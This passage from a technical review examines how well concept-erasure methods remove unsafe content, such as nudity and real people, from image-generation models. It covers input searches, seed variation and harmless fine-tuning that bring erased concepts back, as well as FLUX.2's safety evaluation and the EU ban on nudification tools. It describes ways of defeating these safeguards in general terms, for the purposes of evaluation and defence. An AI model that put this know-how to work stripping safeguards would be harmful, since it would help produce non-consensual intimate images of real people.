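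UCE's results vary the most between studies. Moon and colleagues tested it on three kinds of unsafe content, including violence, and found that it reduced the share of unsafe images only from 65% to 60%. It also ranked sixth of seven for removal across all 33 targets, yet it had the best average rank. Five of the nine columns in that ranking measure image quality or preserved abilities, and only three measure removal, so the average favours methods that change the model less. A developer who needs to block a dangerous concept would want to give removal more weight.

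How well a method preserves other concepts can also vary greatly between benchmarks. UCE ranked at or near the top in EraseBench, SEE and the test by Moon and colleagues, but on UnlearnCanvas it preserved far fewer of the other styles than ESD did, although both removed nearly all the targeted ones. The benchmark's specially fine-tuned model and the choice of concepts to preserve may both have put UCE at a disadvantage, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

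UnlearnCanvas also helps explain why erasing objects with ESD damaged artistic styles much more than erasing them with SalUn. Many of ESD's edited images no longer contained a clear object, and the classifier labelled most of them as "sea" or "trees". SalUn, which trains the model to draw a different concept in place of the target, turned the erased objects into 11 different ones and kept more of the style.

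Changing how the target is defined can also change a ranking. When Chen and colleagues gave ESD-u the single word "nudity", it removed 72% of the nudity on I2P, but when they gave it 14 words covering nudity, violence and horror, it removed only 6% of all the unsafe images. They suspect that its settings need adjusting for each concept, so a comparison at default settings may partly measure how well those defaults suit the target.

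*eval-unlearn* (2026) makes results comparable by running all the methods on a common base model with nine standard measures, and it publishes the settings alongside the scores. Someone still has to choose the concepts and decide how much each measure counts.

None of the six comparisons covers a diffusion transformer. Smaller tests, such as GEM's erasure of Son Goku from FLUX.1, suggest that these models have the same problem. But nobody has yet run tests as broad as EraseBench or SEE on FLUX.1, so it is unclear whether the methods that preserve neighbouring concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 would also preserve them there.

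## Whether an erased concept is gone

When an edited model responds to "a photo of a dog" with a picture of an empty field, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped drawing them in response to the word "dog". *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes these two outcomes. Avoidance steers generation away from a concept when a prompt names it, but leaves the model able to draw it. Destruction makes the model unlikely to draw the concept under any conditions. Any ability that remains in the weights is residual knowledge, like the memorized images that survived pruning.

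### Avoidance and destruction

Bayes' rule shows why an ordinary prompt can't tell the two apart. The probability that a model draws image $x$ for prompt $c$ is

$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the image without a prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ measures how strongly the model associates the prompt with that image. Avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every image that contains the concept.

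Suppose 1% of the pictures a model generates without a prompt contain a dog, and the word "dog" fits those pictures 1,000 times better than any others. The prompt "dog" then produces a dog 91% of the time. An edit can lower that figure to 1% through avoidance, by making the word fit all pictures equally well, or through destruction, by leaving the word's fit unchanged but reducing the share of unprompted pictures that contain a dog to one in 100,000. The two edits give different results only for another input that the model still associates with dogs as strongly as it once did the word. That input produces a dog 91% of the time after avoidance and 1% of the time after destruction.

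A method's effect doesn't always match its stated aim. Lu and colleagues found that ESD behaves like avoidance in practice, although its derivation starts from the goal of lowering $P(x)$ for images of the target, which suggests destruction. Its loss only changes what the model predicts when the prompt names the target.

### Tests for residual knowledge

They compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. Five were UCE, RECE, both versions of ESD, and STEREO, which trains the model against inputs that bring the concept back. The other two were gradient ascent and Task Vector. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the target less likely. Task Vector first trains a copy to draw the target more readily, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

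One way to test erasure is to search for inputs that still produce the concept. Under the strongest search, recognition of the erased concepts rose from 4.4% to 71.2% with UCE, and from 0.0% to 6.3% with STEREO. But classifiers recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of images after STEREO, compared with 75.0% after UCE. This general damage explains part of STEREO's resistance, since a model that draws everything worse will also draw fewer erased concepts. It can't explain most of it, because unrelated concepts were still recognisable in about half of the images.

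Kowalczuk and colleagues set a limit on search effort for memorized images. Without such a limit, a high recovery rate is good evidence that a model retains some knowledge of an erased concept, but it is not an exact measure of that knowledge.

Another group of tests checks whether visual context brings the concept back. In one, the edited model finishes a picture that the unedited model began. A separate test checks whether extra randomness during generation is enough, without any search for a special input. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concept, with unrelated concepts in the last column:

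| Method | Unedited model drew 5 of 50 steps | Unedited model drew 10 of 50 steps | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.0% | 78.0% | – | – |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
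| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

STEREO resisted the input search and the extra randomness, but recovery of the erased concept rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unedited model drew more of the picture first. Some of that recovery comes from the unedited model, because the picture already has much of its composition when the edited model takes over. However, models edited with gradient ascent and Task Vector started from equally advanced pictures and rarely completed them as the target. STEREO therefore seems to leave more of the model's ability to draw the concept in the later steps.

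In the other test of visual context, the edited model fills a gap in a picture of the concept. The classification results are hard to interpret because the classifier is given the whole picture, including the intact part. It recognised the concept in 62–69% of images across the seven methods, compared with 78% for the unedited model. CLIP scores for the gap alone are more informative. They range from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. Task Vector resisted the input search about as well as STEREO, yet it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

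The figures for extra randomness come from the best match among several attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives a positive chance of recovering the concept. They assume that the model still contains traces of the concept, and that chance can be too small to matter.

Finally, they looked at what each model drew in place of the erased concept as the edit became stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one nearby concept, while ESD produced varied images, much like a model without a prompt. They interpret a consistent replacement as a sign that the concept was destroyed, because the prompt still guides the model towards the missing concept and the model draws the nearest thing it can. This sign is unreliable for methods such as concept ablation, which train the model to draw a chosen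 substitute.

No method both strongly resisted recovery of the erased concept and preserved unrelated concepts well. Gradient ascent came closest to destroying the erased concept on these tests, but it had the lowest accuracy on unrelated ones. Lu and colleagues note that it isn't clear what perfect erasure would mean. For example, someone who removes Van Gogh's style might or might not want Edvard Munch's removed too.

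### Dependence on the starting noise

An erased concept can also return with no change to the prompt or the model. Each picture starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, and many benchmarks use one fixed seed per prompt. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt that passes with one seed also passes with others.

One test used 200 nudity prompts, with one image per prompt from the benchmark's fixed seed and 20 per prompt from other seeds. An image failed if a nudity detector scored it above 0.5. After ESD had edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the failure rate was similar for the fixed seed (28 of 200 images, or 14.0%) and the other seeds (510 of 4,000, or 12.75%). But even for prompts that passed with the fixed seed, 7% of the images from other seeds contained nudity after editing with ESD, and 25% did after editing with UCE.

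A benchmark with one seed can estimate the average failure rate over many prompts well, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe. If every prompt that passed had an independent 7% chance of failing on each image, 77% of those prompts would fail at least once in 20 attempts. The real share is probably lower, because some prompts are likely to fail repeatedly and others never.

Even 20 clean images are limited evidence. A prompt that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 times in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 images without a failure. Test results would be more informative if, besides the average, they included the number of seeds and the share of prompts that failed at least once.

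Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how erasure methods train. These methods sample starting noise at random, and many samples don't produce the target at all, so training on them does little to remove it. Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates images from 20 noise samples at a time and has a classifier score each image for the target. Sample $i$, with score $a_i$, then receives the weight

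$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\bar a+\gamma}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With four samples that score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The method trains on only the four samples with the largest weights out of each 20, and leaves the underlying erasure loss unchanged.

With this change, failures among 4,000 images fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, and from 693 to 326 for Receler. Training and evaluation used different classifiers, and human ratings of 2,000 images per method gave similar results. General quality, measured by FID, improved slightly for ESD but worsened for ACE, from 18.45 to 18.97. Training needs fewer updates but takes longer overall, because the program has to generate all the candidate images.

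The approach also reduced failures on three newer models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [dev]. It doesn't rule out failures, because neither training nor testing can cover every possible starting noise.

### Concepts that return after harmless fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a published model to add a subject, a style or a specialised skill. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the fine-tuning images don't contain it. They call this effect concept resurgence.

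They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each edited model on harmless images. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often automatic classifiers recognised the erased content in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after fine-tuning. SDD is a method similar to ESD.

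| Method | 100 celebrities | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
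| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

EraseDiff had removed the three objects almost completely, but fine-tuning brought them back almost completely. Some of the other results are weak evidence about resurgence, because SalUn had not removed the objects before fine-tuning and SDD had left more than half of the celebrities recognisable. The table omits SDD's results for unsafe content because the edited model could no longer generate any images properly.

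UCE's edits lasted best through fine-tuning for celebrities and objects, but UCE had barely reduced unsafe content in the first place. On prompts chosen because they had at least a 70% chance of producing an inappropriate image, the rate of unsafe content was 64.9% before fine-tuning and 67.0% afterwards. The small increase shows only that fine-tuning didn't make a weak edit much weaker. MACE was more useful for unsafe content because it removed more and lost little of that reduction after fine-tuning.

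Resurgence was milder for a single copyrighted character. After edits to remove Iron Man, fine-tuning brought recognition to 37% for EraseDiff and 10% for ESD, while UCE stayed at zero. But resurgence can happen quickly, and in one test with MACE, 20 training steps with 250 images brought back some of ten erased celebrities.

An erased concept can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model sometimes drew a car, the erased concept, when prompted for an aeroplane. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD in at least one of their object tests, but not with SalUn, Scissorhands or EraseDiff. Testing only with prompts that name the erased concept would miss this.

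Other groups have found a similar problem. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that suppressed harmful content returned after fine-tuning on benign data. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that includes multilingual and specialised fine-tuning, shows examples of this problem with ESD, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO. The last three methods train or edit the model to resist inputs that recover the concept, so such resistance does not guarantee that an erasure will survive further training.

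### Why fine-tuning can restore a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues study the cause in a much simpler model, where one matrix $W$ predicts the noise in an image vector $x_t$. They treat a concept as a set of directions $C$ and assume the edit has worked perfectly, so $W$ produces no output in those directions. If $P_C$ is the projection onto $C$, this means $P_C W=0$.

In this model, fine-tuning changes $W$ along another set of directions, $S$. If a training step has a component in the erased directions, $C$, it brings back some of what was erased. For example, suppose the erased direction is $(1,0)$ and the new training pushes along $(0.1,\,0.995)$. The two directions are almost at right angles, but a step of length 1 still moves the weights by 0.1 in the erased direction.

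Two formulas give lower bounds on the effect:

$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W L\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}$$

$$\lVert P_C\,\Delta W\rVert_F \ge \frac{2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda+(1-\alpha_t)}$$

The first concerns the training gradient, and the second concerns the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta W$. As before, $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when the image contains little noise. When $S$ and $C$ are single directions, the overlap $\gamma$ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new training images along the erased directions.

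With $\gamma=0.01$, as in the example, and $\alpha_t=0.9$, the gradient in the erased direction is at least 0.063. If the images vary a lot in that direction ($\lambda=1$), the weights change by at least 0.063. If the images hardly vary in that direction ($\lambda=0.01$), the bound rises to 0.58, because the loss is almost flat and the weights must change a lot before training converges. This could explain how a small overlap has a large effect.

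The formulas don't prove the general claim that any overlap causes the erased concept to return. When $S$ contains several directions, $\gamma$ uses the one that overlaps least with the concept. If even one is at right angles to $C$, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. This always happens when the new training covers more directions than the concept does. The basic intuition is sound, because any training step with a component in an erased direction changes the weights in that direction, but the formulas don't show how large the effect will be.

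The model also doesn't account for why UCE's erasure lasted longer than ESD's. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because UCE maps a name directly to a general concept such as "a person" and changes only cross-attention. They found no resurgence after UCE when they fine-tuned with LoRA, and only a little when they trained all the weights or just the cross-attention layers. But celebrities returned after ESD even when it had also edited only cross-attention, so the location of the edit can't be the whole explanation. The direct mapping may matter more, although they did not test it separately.

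The analysis covers a linear model, whereas a real image generator has many nonlinear layers. It gives reason to expect some resurgence of erased concepts, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the risk for a particular edit.

### Training against recovery: STEREO and AEGIS

Several newer methods are designed to make erasure more permanent. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) first alternates between erasing the concept and looking for inputs that bring it back. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using all the inputs it has collected. Starting again limits the damage that can build up over repeated edits such as RECE's.

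The final training also uses an anchor, a concept that the model should keep, and steers predictions towards it and away from the collected inputs. Lu and colleagues' results show that this gives strong resistance to input searches but doesn't prevent serious losses in other concepts. *SuMa* (2025), which introduces a competing method, likewise finds that STEREO resists a strong input search but reduces image quality.

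*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single word is often a poor target for erasure. After ESD erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's predictions for "naked" also changed a lot, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. AEGIS therefore looks for a vector near the centre of the related words and erases that instead. It updates this vector as the model changes and trains against inputs that could recover the concept.

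To protect other concepts, AEGIS penalises the distance between the edited weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$$

AEGIS applies this penalty only when the penalty's gradient conflicts with the erasure gradient. The adjustment resembles the one in EraseAnything++, except that AEGIS starts with a weak correction and can strengthen it during training. AEGIS also needs no separate set of images to preserve.

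The AEGIS paper compares the methods on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the hardest of three prompt searches recovered nudity, along with general quality:

| Method | Nudity recovered | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 17.10 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 19.34 | 29.0 |
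| STEREO | 45.8% | 18.27 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 33.62 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 17.43 | 30.3 |

AEGIS resisted recovery of the erased concept best and changed general quality only slightly. The comparison puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net and AdvUnlearn normally edits the text encoder. Their best evidence for the new target is that using it in ESD, with nothing else changed, cut recovery from 76% to 26% under one of the three searches.

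The evidence that AEGIS preserves other concepts is weaker, because the main experiments rely on FID and CLIP scores and don't measure recognition of similar concepts. Results also depend on the target concept. Removing churches raised FID from 16.70 to 19.06, and the hardest search still recovered churches for 28% of prompts.

AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the hardest search recovered nudity for 35.9% of prompts. The paper attributes this to the newer model's different text encoder and training data, which may make its concepts harder to separate, but it doesn't test the two causes separately. Its main experiments cover only prompts, so they don't show whether the erasure survives later fine-tuning.

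### Preparing for later fine-tuning: ResAlign

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that models edited to resist adversarial prompts could still relearn an erased concept when fine-tuned on it. Preventing relearning is a separate goal, which an editing method can target directly.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, do this with ResAlign. During erasure, their method simulates what a later user might do and penalises any harmful ability that returns:

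$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\beta\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each aim. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at denoising unsafe images, so the bracket is positive if fine-tuning restores some of that ability. In ResAlign, $L_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to the original ones.

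Calculating how each starting weight affects the result of a whole training run would take too much memory. ResAlign approximates the run by assuming that fine-tuning finds a compromise between fitting the new images and staying close to the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new images and $\gamma$, which ResAlign sets to 1, controls how far the weights can move.

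Suppose a model has a single weight and draws unsafe images whenever that weight exceeds 1.5. Fine-tuning on new images, with loss $L_{\text{FT}}=\tfrac12(\theta'-4)^2$, moves the weight halfway to 4. A model that starts at 0 moves to 2 and becomes unsafe, while one that starts at $-2$ moves to 1 and stays safe. Both are safe before fine-tuning, so an ordinary erasure test can't distinguish them, but ResAlign's objective favours the one that starts at $-2$.

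Real users could fine-tune a model in many ways, so ResAlign varies the datasets, training methods and settings in its simulated fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that it preserved safety better than earlier methods across a range of datasets and fine-tuning procedures, even when the new data included some harmful images. They also found that models made safer with earlier methods could become almost as harmful as they were originally after training on harmless images alone.

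ResAlign has to simulate fine-tuning and calculate second derivatives during the edit, and it needs a set of unsafe images with prompts. It also makes the model somewhat worse at following harmless prompts, although with the gentler setting the model lost only 3% of its composition score in *Erasure or Erosion?*. The approximation is most plausible when later training stays close to the starting weights, so the concept could still return after long or aggressive fine-tuning.

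### Different tests, different rankings

The same method can look permanent on one test and fragile on another. UCE was the easiest method to reverse when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that bring back an erased concept. But in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues on erased celebrities, it was the hardest to reverse through harmless fine-tuning. UCE changes how the model responds to a name, and further training on other names may leave that change in place. The model can still keep the ability to draw the person when given a different input.

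SalUn shows the opposite pattern. When Komaei Koma and colleagues changed the starting noise for nudity prompts that had passed once, only 1% of SalUn's images failed, the lowest of the published methods they compared. But after Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a SalUn model, 93.9% of its images recognisably showed the erased celebrities. The two studies used different targets, and SalUn had removed the celebrities less completely even before fine-tuning. But its result on unsafe content after fine-tuning was also poor, at 87.2%.

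Even two input searches can give different results. With their strongest search, Lu and colleagues recovered an average of only 6.3% of concepts from STEREO. In the AEGIS comparison, the strongest search succeeded for 42% of prompts for churches and 48% for Van Gogh's style, two concepts that Lu and colleagues had also tested. Differences in prompts, scoring and training settings may account for some of the gap. A low recovery rate therefore applies only to the edited model and search that were tested, and a stronger search may recover much more.

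## What developers can claim about safety in released models

Most results so far come from researchers who made one edit to a model that someone else released. A company that releases its own model usually combines several safeguards and tests them together. Such tests come closer to what users will experience, but they make it harder to tell how much any one safeguard contributes.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

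FLUX.2 is a family of five open-weight models that generate images from text and edit uploaded pictures. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters, and the four [klein] models have 4 to 9 billion. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is the developer's own account of how it tried to stop the models from producing non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material.

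The company first removed several categories of nude and pornographic images, as well as known abuse material, from the training data. It then fine-tuned the trained models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts in response to both text prompts and uploaded pictures. The licences for its most capable open-weight models prohibit unlawful use and require filters. After release, the company looks for misuse and asks websites to take down services that break its rules.

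The fine-tuning is a form of concept erasure, but Black Forest Labs does not say whether it was localized. The company could have trained every weight, a few blocks or a LoRA that it later merged into the model. The results therefore can't show whether editing a small part of FLUX.2 would work as well.

An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models before release with about 3,800 prompts, and people judged the images. According to Black Forest Labs, the fine-tuning reduced failures by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development). The released models also failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests and chose what to publish.

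A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If an early checkpoint failed on 40% of prompts, a 77% reduction would lower the failure rate to 9.2%, and a 98% reduction would lower it to 0.8%. The company's text omits the starting rates, the final rates, and which model or type of test produced each end of the range.

Even a low failure rate can matter when someone runs the model on their own computer, because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, 200 attempts would produce at least one failure 63% of the time. A hosted service could suspend the user's account long before the 200th attempt.

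The comparison with earlier checkpoints is better evidence about fine-tuning than the comparison with rivals, because it involves the same family of models. It is still imperfect, since Cinder also tested the models before and after distillation, which may have changed what they could draw. The rivals had different training data and designs, and Cinder tested any model that accepted only one kind of input on that kind alone.

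The company also used early test results to guide further fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but if the final test reused those prompts or close variants, the model may have improved more on them than on new ones. The published account doesn't specify whether the final prompts were new. *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' information page for the largest model, describes a similar sequence that ended with a separate test of about 2,800 prompts before release.

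Cinder's evaluation did not measure resistance to later modification. Black Forest Labs predicts that its safeguards will be harder to get around than those of other models. Concept resurgence has undone many erasures on older models, and people are already modifying FLUX.2 [dev], whose page lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions.

The five models' licences differ in how much they restrict use. FLUX.2 [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter models have a non-commercial licence, which requires anyone who uses [dev] to apply filters or review images manually. The two smallest models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on what people use them for. The company expects its lightest models to be the most widely used on personal computers, so safeguards inside the weights matter most for the models with the least restrictive licence. The company reports that the [klein] models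 had the fewest failures, which is encouraging, although a smaller model may fail less partly because it can depict less.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing open-weight models. It also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let people run a model in a browser. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examines what happens in practice.

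Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model a picture of a person, AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, with a plain request to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied.

Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole platform. The test also can't distinguish a model that nobody had tried to make safe from one whose safeguards failed. But the test sets a very low standard, since a safeguard that can't block a plain request is unlikely to stop a determined user.

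The researchers also collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the finished output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Reading a Space's code would miss any safeguard inside the model's weights, so the direct test of the nine models is a useful complement.

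To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests, sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

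They consider 73% a lower bound for such tools because their Spaces did not advertise sexual content. This is uncertain because, to protect privacy, they did not record who sent each request, and a few people who kept rewording a failed request could account for many of the entries.

Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. Most erasure studies that deal with real people remove celebrities whose names the model has learned. Even if such an edit worked perfectly, it would not protect the private individuals who are the targets of nearly all these requests.

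The study appeared in late July 2026. Within days, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face how it had made sure that Spaces followed its policies and what it had done since the findings came out.

### Why erasing a word may not protect a photograph

Many image-editing models turn the uploaded photograph into tokens and add them to the same attention sequence as the text. With the notation used earlier for attention, the information that reaches position $j$ of the new image is then

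$$o_j = \sum_{i\in\text{text}} A_{ji}\,v_i \;+ \sum_{i\in\text{photo}} A_{ji}\,v_i \;+ \sum_{i\in\text{new image}} A_{ji}\,v_i$$

An edit that changes the output for a word directly affects only the first sum. Suppose a position on the face gives a weight of 0.2 to a person's name and 0.8 to the photograph, and both have the value $(1,0)$, where the first entry stands for that person's features. The output is $(1,0)$. If an edit reduces the name's value to zero, the output only falls to $(0.8,0)$, so the face remains recognisable. Users usually don't need the name, because the photograph already shows whom they mean.

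Nudity is somewhat different because the photograph usually shows a clothed person and the request to undress them comes from the text, so a word-based edit can act on that request. But the user can describe the result in other words, and the text has less to specify because the photograph already shows the pose, skin tone and outline of the body. Lu and colleagues also found that visual context can help bring back an erased concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

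The training inputs add to the problem. ESD and concept ablation train the model on text prompts, so nothing in their losses controls what it does when a photograph is present. Concept ablation's loss could include one:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c,y) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\hat c,y)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the uploaded photograph, $c$ is a request to undress the person, and $\hat c$ is a harmless instruction, such as one that changes only the background. The training set would need many kinds of photograph and request, plus examples that protect legitimate edits, such as changing a coat. Developers would also have to test the model with photographs, because I2P and most other erasure benchmarks contain only text. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned and tested FLUX.2 with both kinds of input, so its evaluation is more relevant to these tools than a text-only benchmark.

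### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoons, or nude images that don't show an identifiable person. The rule on abuse material has an exception where national law recognises a right to make or handle it, and the regulation gives safety testing as an example.

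A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law in either of two cases:

- It intends the system to make the prohibited material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse.

A person or organisation that uses a system breaks the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The ban therefore doesn't outlaw every model that could produce an intimate image. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*) that the ban concerns a system's intended purpose and use rather than the technology itself.

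Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content filters, usage restrictions, and ways to detect and report abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The assessment must also consider foreseeable ways around them.

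Weight edits are not on the list, but the list is open-ended and refusal training also changes a model's weights, so an edit that suppresses a concept could reasonably count as a technical safeguard. The provider would still need evidence that the edit is adequate by itself for the particular system, including how the system responds to uploaded photographs if it accepts them. Published results give little reason to rely on an edit alone, since even GEM did not remove all the nudity from FLUX.1.

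A weight edit is also a poor match for what the law prohibits, which is the combination of nudity, an identifiable person and the absence of consent. A model can't tell from a photograph whether someone has consented, so an edit has to suppress realistic nudity much more broadly, including lawful artistic and medical images. For systems intended to make intimate images lawfully, the recital instead calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which has to be done outside the weights.

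The new paragraphs of Article 5 don't define "significant technical modification", a term that matters a great deal for open-weight models. Rewording a prompt clearly doesn't qualify, but weeks of training on new images probably does. Simple steps such as deleting a filter from the code, loading an adapter that someone else trained, or restoring the original text encoder fall somewhere in between. If regulators regard these steps as minor, a developer would have to show that its safeguards still work after them, and a filter that a user can delete would do little to meet that requirement.

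The duty to correct misuse is also harder to meet once the weights are public. A developer can publish a repaired version but can't withdraw every copy of the old one, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. The recital partly allows for this, because it requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the way the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases.

Official guidance may settle some of these questions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office are responsible for enforcement. In June 2026, Soares found that only eight member states had named an authority, and that many authorities still lacked the legal powers to act.

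On the day the EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how these apps reach users through their services, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

### Data filtering, weight edits and hosted filters

The main technical safeguards act at different times, and this largely determines who can remove them:

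| | Data filtering | Weight edit | Filter on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | before or during training | after training | on every request |
| Still present in a downloaded copy | yes | yes | no |
| How a user might defeat it | train the model on new images | fine-tune the model, find another input, or use an unedited copy | find an input that the filter misses |
| How the developer can improve it | train a new model | release a new version | update it at once for everyone |
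| Can use account history or proof of consent | no | no | yes |

Data filtering leaves a model with less residual knowledge of a concept to recover than erasure does, because the model has seen little of that concept in training. But filters miss images, and a model can combine what it learned from harmless images to produce harmful ones. Black Forest Labs cites this second problem as one reason it filters adult nudity as well as known abuse material. Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct, and filtering isn't always more effective than an edit, as the earlier comparison of Stable Diffusion 2.0 with ESD showed.

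Outsiders can rarely judge how well a company filtered its training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), published under a California law, states that the company takes steps to filter harmful and illegal content, but it doesn't give the number of images removed or the filters' error rate.

Two models from 2022 show how much the form of release can matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with the first version of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, offered the model only as a hosted service, checked prompts and finished images, and could suspend users. People still got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of specific people.

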